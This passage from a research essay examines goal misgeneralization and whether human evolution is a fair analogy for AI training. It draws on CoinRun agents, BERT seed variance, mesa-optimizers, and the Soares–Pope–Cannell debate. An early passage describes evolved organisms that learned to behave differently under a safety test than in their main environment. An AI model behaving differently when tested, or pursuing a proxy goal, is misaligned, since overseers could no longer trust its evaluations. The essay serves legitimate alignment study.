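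Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the main environment, but replication rates kept rising. The organisms now sometimes skipped the tasks that sped up their replication. One that skipped such a task half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and could then replicate faster in the main environment. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each lineage in real time and removing any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

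How Thompson's circuit behaved on other chips did not affect its selection. In Ofria's experiment, the test removed fast replicators and the main environment rewarded them, so selection favoured organisms that behaved differently in the two places. A designer could create the same pressure by using a separate safety test to remove candidates that misbehave, while the main score rewards the misbehaviour. Candidates could then evolve to behave differently in the test without any foresight.

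### Same score, different rule

In ordinary neural networks, a little randomness in training can decide which of the systems with tied scores appears. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT, a language model from 2018, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started from the same pretrained network and differed only in the random starting weights of the final layer and the order of the training examples. They scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent on ordinary test examples, and two copies gave the same answer 93.1 percent of the time on average.

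The harder test included pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor". The second sentence doesn't follow from the first, but a network that only checks whether the words match will classify it as following. On pairs like this, the 100 networks scored from 0 to 66.2 percent, where guessing would give 50. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work that found the networks using grammar and those matching words in separate basins, which are low-error regions with higher error between them. Chance during training presumably determined which solution each network learned.

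Selecting the top scorers helps little when the scores are this close. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports training the smaller version of BERT 1,000 times on another language task. The 15 percent of networks that did best on one set of examples beat the average on a second set by only 0.09 points.

The breeder's equation gives almost the same figure. Test scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but the networks' true accuracy varied by an estimated 0.21. Differences in true accuracy therefore made up about 7 percent of the variance in scores, and this share is the equation's heritability. The top 15 percent of a bell curve averages 1.55 standard deviations above the mean. If scores on the first set varied as much as those on the second, the selected runs would average 1.24 points above the mean on the first set,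 and 7 percent of that is 0.09 points. For the larger BERT, differences in true accuracy made up about 86 percent of the variance, so picking the best runs should help much more, though it would still select for accuracy on examples of the same kind.

BERT is very old, but the 2026 chemistry runs of Hoy and colleagues showed a similar pattern. Runs with nearly equal scores differed greatly in how far training had changed the model. It is unknown whether any of the resulting models would do badly in other conditions.

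### Doing the wrong thing well

A word-matching network can only give wrong answers, but an agent that acts over many steps can competently do something nobody wanted. Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on simple video games using gradient-based reinforcement learning, then changed one feature of each game (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021).

| Game | During training | In the test | What the agent did |
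|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | The coin is always at the right-hand end | The coin is anywhere | Ran to the right-hand end, generally ignoring the coin |
| Maze with cheese | The cheese is always in the upper right corner | The cheese is anywhere | Went to the upper right corner |
| Maze with objects | A yellow line gives the reward | A red line and a yellow gem | Went to the gem 89 percent of the time |
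| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests |

Goal misgeneralization is their term for an agent that keeps its skills in new conditions but earns little reward because it appears to pursue something else. To make "appears to pursue" precise, they compare two explanations of the agent's path τ. In one, an agent pursues some reward R. In the other, a "device" follows an arbitrary rule d:

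p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d)

Here η gives the prior probability of each reward or rule. The policy misgeneralizes its goal if test reward is low and p_agt exceeds p_dev on average.

Suppose an agent takes ten steps straight into a corner, with four possible moves at each step. If all fixed rules are equally likely, the chance of this path is 1 in 4¹⁰, or about one in a million. If the agent is equally likely to be heading for any of 100 squares, and this is the only shortest route to the corner, the chance is 1 in 100. Pursuit of the corner therefore explains the path better by a factor of about 10,000. This definition concerns only behaviour, so it requires no claim about what the agent feels or thinks.

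The agents made these mistakes consistently across random seeds, unlike the 100 BERT networks. Comparing several trained copies on a harder test would reveal that BERT's results depend on luck, but in CoinRun every copy runs past the coin, so their agreement would be falsely reassuring. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a proxy when it correlates with the reward in training and is easier to learn, because it uses simpler features or gives more frequent feedback. "Go right" is presumably easier to learn than "find the coin".

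Placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. A little variation isn't always enough, though. When the cheese's position varied within a region near the corner of the maze, agents kept relying on location until that region was quite large. Someone also has to know which feature to vary.

More recent work hasn't removed the difficulty. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that agents that propose their own intermediate targets misgeneralize goals less when an estimator rejects bad targets. But an estimator that checks only whether the agent can reach a target would accept the right-hand end of a CoinRun level, which is easy to reach. Dharna and colleagues conclude from their 2026 case studies that training still produces unintended solutions with large pretrained models, which can make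 the problem worse. The case studies cover several kinds of failure, so they don't measure how often a recent model pursues the wrong goal in new conditions.

### The argument from human evolution

Langosco and colleagues also give human evolution as an example. Natural selection favours genes that leave more copies, yet people generally care more about food and love than about the number of their descendants. Contraception separates sex from reproduction, much as moving the coin separated it from the right-hand end. A strong appetite for rich food is useful when food is scarce, as keys were in training, and less useful when food is plentiful.

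Evan Hubinger and colleagues made this example central to a theory in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They call evolution a base optimizer, which searches over genes. It produced people, who search over plans and have objectives of their own. Training could likewise produce a network that searches for ways to achieve some objective, which may not match the one used in training. They call such a network a mesa-optimizer.

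In 2022, Nate Soares argued that he expects AI's good behaviour to fail to carry over just as its capabilities leap forward, which he calls the sharp left turn. He compares this to human evolution. Early humans ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, and they couldn't reason about genetic fitness. When their descendants became able to, they didn't adopt it as their aim, and they invented condoms to have sex without reproducing. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares made the comparison for a general audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that training a system for a result doesn't make it want that result, and that nobody can reliably predict what it will want instead.

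Even when selection works well, it can favour proxies because they raise the score. Langosco and colleagues cite Satinder Singh and colleagues (2010), who note that agents with limited experience or computing power often earn more of the true reward when they train on a proxy. For example, a person who had to work out how each meal would affect the number of their grandchildren would probably do worse than one who got hungry.

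### Does evolution resemble training?

Quintin Pope's *Evolution Provides No Evidence for the Sharp Left Turn* (2023) disputes the comparison between evolution and gradient descent. He argues that evolution never adjusts a person's values directly. It shapes the genes, which build a brain with certain learning rules and sources of reward and pain. The person then acquires values over a lifetime of learning, and the next generation starts again. Gradient descent, by contrast, adjusts the parameters that produce a network's behaviour, millions of times, in response to that behaviour.

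On this view, training is better compared to learning within one lifetime. Given their reward circuits and upbringing, people usually come to value the things those rewards favoured, such as food and company. Pope also thinks human capability rose suddenly because culture let people accumulate learning that had mostly been lost at each death. That learning then far outpaced the slow changes in the genes. Network training doesn't lose learning in a comparable way, so it lacks this source of sudden gains.

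This is a strong objection to predicting an AI's future from the history of one species. It is weaker against the modest claim that optimizing a system for X needn't make it want X, which CoinRun shows without involving evolution. Within-lifetime learning isn't wholly reassuring either, because many people choose not to pursue their own reward signals directly, for example by refusing a drug they know would feel wonderful. This too is a gap between what training reinforced and what the learner wants, though a designer might welcome it.

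*Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength* argues that fitness was never a target at all. Selection favoured particular traits, and people mostly still pursue the things those traits direct them to. A reader replied that calling fitness "the objective" is sloppy, but that natural selection is still a reasonable analogy for training that instils the wrong goal. The dispute is partly about description, since the CoinRun agent also keeps doing what training reinforced, which was running right, even though the designer wanted it to get the coin. Still, the objection suggests that to predict behaviour in new conditions, it is better to ask which specific behaviours earned reward than what the score was meant to achieve.

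### Are people a success by evolution's measure?

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Jacob Cannell argues that human evolution is an example of selection succeeding. If evolution has anything like a score, he says, it is the number of gene copies, and he puts the human score at more than 10,000 times that of a typical great ape species. In his view, a designer who cares about the score should judge the result by it, whether or not people consciously aim to reproduce. He adds that if growing intelligence usually made behavior stop serving reproduction, there should be ruins left by intelligent species that stopped having children, and nobody has found any.

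He adds that selection has several layers of protection. Some people do want large families, and if the other drives began to fail, the genes that contribute to that wish would become more common.

The main reply in the discussion under the post is that selection favours genes that increase their share of the population, and doesn't maximise the number of copies. Suppose carriers of a gene always leave 1 percent more offspring than non-carriers, but everyone leaves 10 percent fewer once the whole population carries it. The gene still spreads and the population may shrink, much as aggressive hens can take over a flock and lower its egg count. Measured by relative share, people who choose to have few children when they could have many are failing badly. The same critic also objects that one can always claim afterwards that whatever a search produced was its goal.

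Cannell answers that selection also operates between groups and species, and that humans are not a failure by any reasonable measure. He counts only extinction as the equivalent of an AI catastrophe. Another commenter defends him by citing current worldwide fertility of about 2.3 children per woman, above the 2.1 needed for a stable population, and expects groups with more children to replace those with fewer. The counterargument is that culture and technology now change much faster than genes, so selection may not have time to correct anything.

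Both sides can be right about the facts, because a system can score highly while pursuing a goal other than the score, as the CoinRun agent did throughout training. Cannell's best point is that the human population grew most in conditions quite unlike those of early human evolution, so the evolved drives carried over well for thousands of years. But effective contraception is recent, and a good record before an option existed is weak evidence of what happens afterward. The missing ruins are also weak evidence, because only one species is known to have reached advanced technology, and Cannell himself notes that people couldn't have observed a history in which their own ancestors died out.

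### Goals that evolve and behaviour that agents learn

Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, built a small system with the structure that Pope describes. Their agents lived on a grid with food, predators and hiding places, and reproduced once they had stored enough energy, without a designer scoring them. Mitchell and Forrest (1993), in *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life*, explain that each agent had two networks. The evaluation network rated the agent's current situation and stayed fixed from birth, so it served as a set of inherited goals. The action network chose the agent's moves. Its starting weights were set by genes, and the agent then adjusted them according to whether each move had improved the rating. Offspring inherited the genes but not the learned changes to the weights.

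Populations with both evolution and learning took longest to die out. Those with learning alone lasted almost as long, and those with evolution alone died out much sooner. Early in a run, the genes that made agents treat nearness to food as good varied little across the population, while the genes for their starting moves varied more. Later the pattern reversed. By then agents were born with a tendency to approach food, so the inherited goal mattered less.

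An agent's behaviour can underdetermine its goals. Two agents with the same inborn habit can approach food equally well even if only one of them rates being near food as good. The difference would show if walls made the habit useless and the agents had to learn a new route. Since the action network never stopped learning, a badly wrong goal could presumably still spoil a good habit, so selection on the goals probably weakened without disappearing. Mitchell and Forrest caution that nobody had fully analysed the effect or measured its strength. In *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, Batali and Grundy (1996) use related simulations to argue that the system an animal uses to evaluate its actions must evolve along with those actions.

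A still simpler model by Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan, which Mitchell and Forrest also describe, suggests how selection under constant conditions can favour networks that cope badly with change. Each network has 20 connections that are fixed on, fixed off or learnable, and only one combination works. A network with ten learnable connections and the rest correct gets 1,000 random guesses at 1,024 combinations, which gives it a 62 percent chance of success. Quicker success means higher fitness, so a network with every connection fixed correctly is the fittest. If the right setting for one connection then changed, that network could never adapt, but one in which that connection was still learnable could.

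### Which kinds of training fit the analogy?

Much of the answer depends on a distinction Midler and Vazquez (2026) draw between two ways evolution can shape a neural network. It can set the network's starting state so that the network learns well, or it can alter the weights to improve performance directly, as most genetic algorithms for neural networks do. The table applies this distinction to the systems discussed here.

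| Process | What selection or training changes | Do descendants inherit what their parents learned? |
|---|---|---|
| Human evolution | Genes that build the brain and its rewards | Only through culture |
| Ackley and Littman's agents | Inherited goals and starting moves | No |
| Genetic algorithms and evolution strategies | All the weights | Usually there is no learning between rounds |
| PBT with evolved inner rewards | Rewards and settings, and which weights survive | Yes, when one agent copies another |
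| Gradient descent | All the weights | One network keeps learning |

Direct parameter search resembles human evolution less than the label "evolutionary" suggests, because it scores and alters the same weights that produce the behaviour. Evolution strategies even estimate a gradient. Pope's objection therefore applies to these methods almost as strongly as to gradient descent. Thompson's circuit is a better guide than human evolution to what can go wrong with them.

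Direct search can produce a learner, however. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment that evolved networks to learn during their lifetimes which objects were food and which were poison. Food and poison always alternated, so the networks evolved to ignore the objects and expect the opposite of the last result. The experimenters fixed this by randomising the order.

PBT with evolved inner rewards, as in Capture the Flag, is closer to the human case. But agents there also copied one another's weights, whereas children are not born with what others have learned. Selection therefore acted on learned behaviour too, so a mismatch would tend to disappear quickly if it lost games. It could persist if it never did, which is the same underdetermination as before.

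As Pope says, the two-level account mostly fails for gradient descent. But Langosco's agents learned by gradient descent and ran past the coin. This failure required only a proxy that fitted the training levels and was easy to learn. For concerns about gradient-trained systems, those experiments are better evidence than the history of contraception.

### Is selective breeding a closer comparison?

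In some ways, breeding resembles all these methods more closely than natural selection does. Unlike natural selection, a breeder has a purpose, picks the score, watches the results and can change the selection rule after a bad generation. A breeder can also test animals in several environments, much as the designer does by moving the coin in 2 percent of levels. But having a purpose doesn't prevent side effects, as the health problems of fast-growing chickens show.

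Breeding is limited as evidence about transfer because breeders usually also control where the animals live afterwards. A farm hen lives in much the same conditions as the birds that breeders selected, and breeders can change those conditions to suit the bird, as they did for the turkeys that were too heavy to mate. A designer who releases an AI system to the public has much less control over the conditions it will face. Breeding also works through genes, as human evolution does, so Pope's point about the two levels applies to it too. Breeding seems a closer comparison than human evolution for a designer's ability to notice and correct errors, but no closer for how learned behaviour carries over to new conditions.

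### What would settle the dispute?

Human evolution supports the possibility that a long and powerful selection process can produce capable agents that don't aim at what it selected for. It also suggests a mechanism, in which agents pursue simpler or more frequent proxies instead of a distant goal. Experiments with trained agents independently support this mechanism. But we can't estimate from human evolution how often this happens, because it is only one case, and people disagree about whether it was a success.

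A better test would train agents on one game in four ways, with the same network design and many seeds. In the first version, selection changes the weights directly. In the second, it changes only the inner rewards and starting weights, and each generation starts learning again from those weights, as in Ackley and Littman's system. The third also copies learned weights, as PBT does, and the fourth uses gradient descent alone. Once agents from all four versions earn the same training score, the experimenter moves the coin and counts how many agents ignore it.

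If Pope is right that the two-level structure explains the human case, agents in the second version should ignore the coin much more often than those in the fourth. Similar rates would suggest that the structure matters little and that human evolution is one instance of a more general problem. With 100 agents per version, rates of 50 and 30 percent would differ by about three standard errors. Repeating the test with the coin placed randomly in 2 or 10 percent of training levels would show which methods benefit most from this easy remedy.

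Testing the dispute between Soares and Cannell requires a second stage, because they disagree about something else. The experimenter could add a tunnel that leads to the right-hand end but bypasses the coin, then test agents of increasing skill. Soares's argument implies that more skilled agents will use the tunnel more and collect fewer coins. Cannell's implies that the population will still score well overall, and that if selection continues with the tunnel in place, agents that seek the coin will take over before the score collapses.
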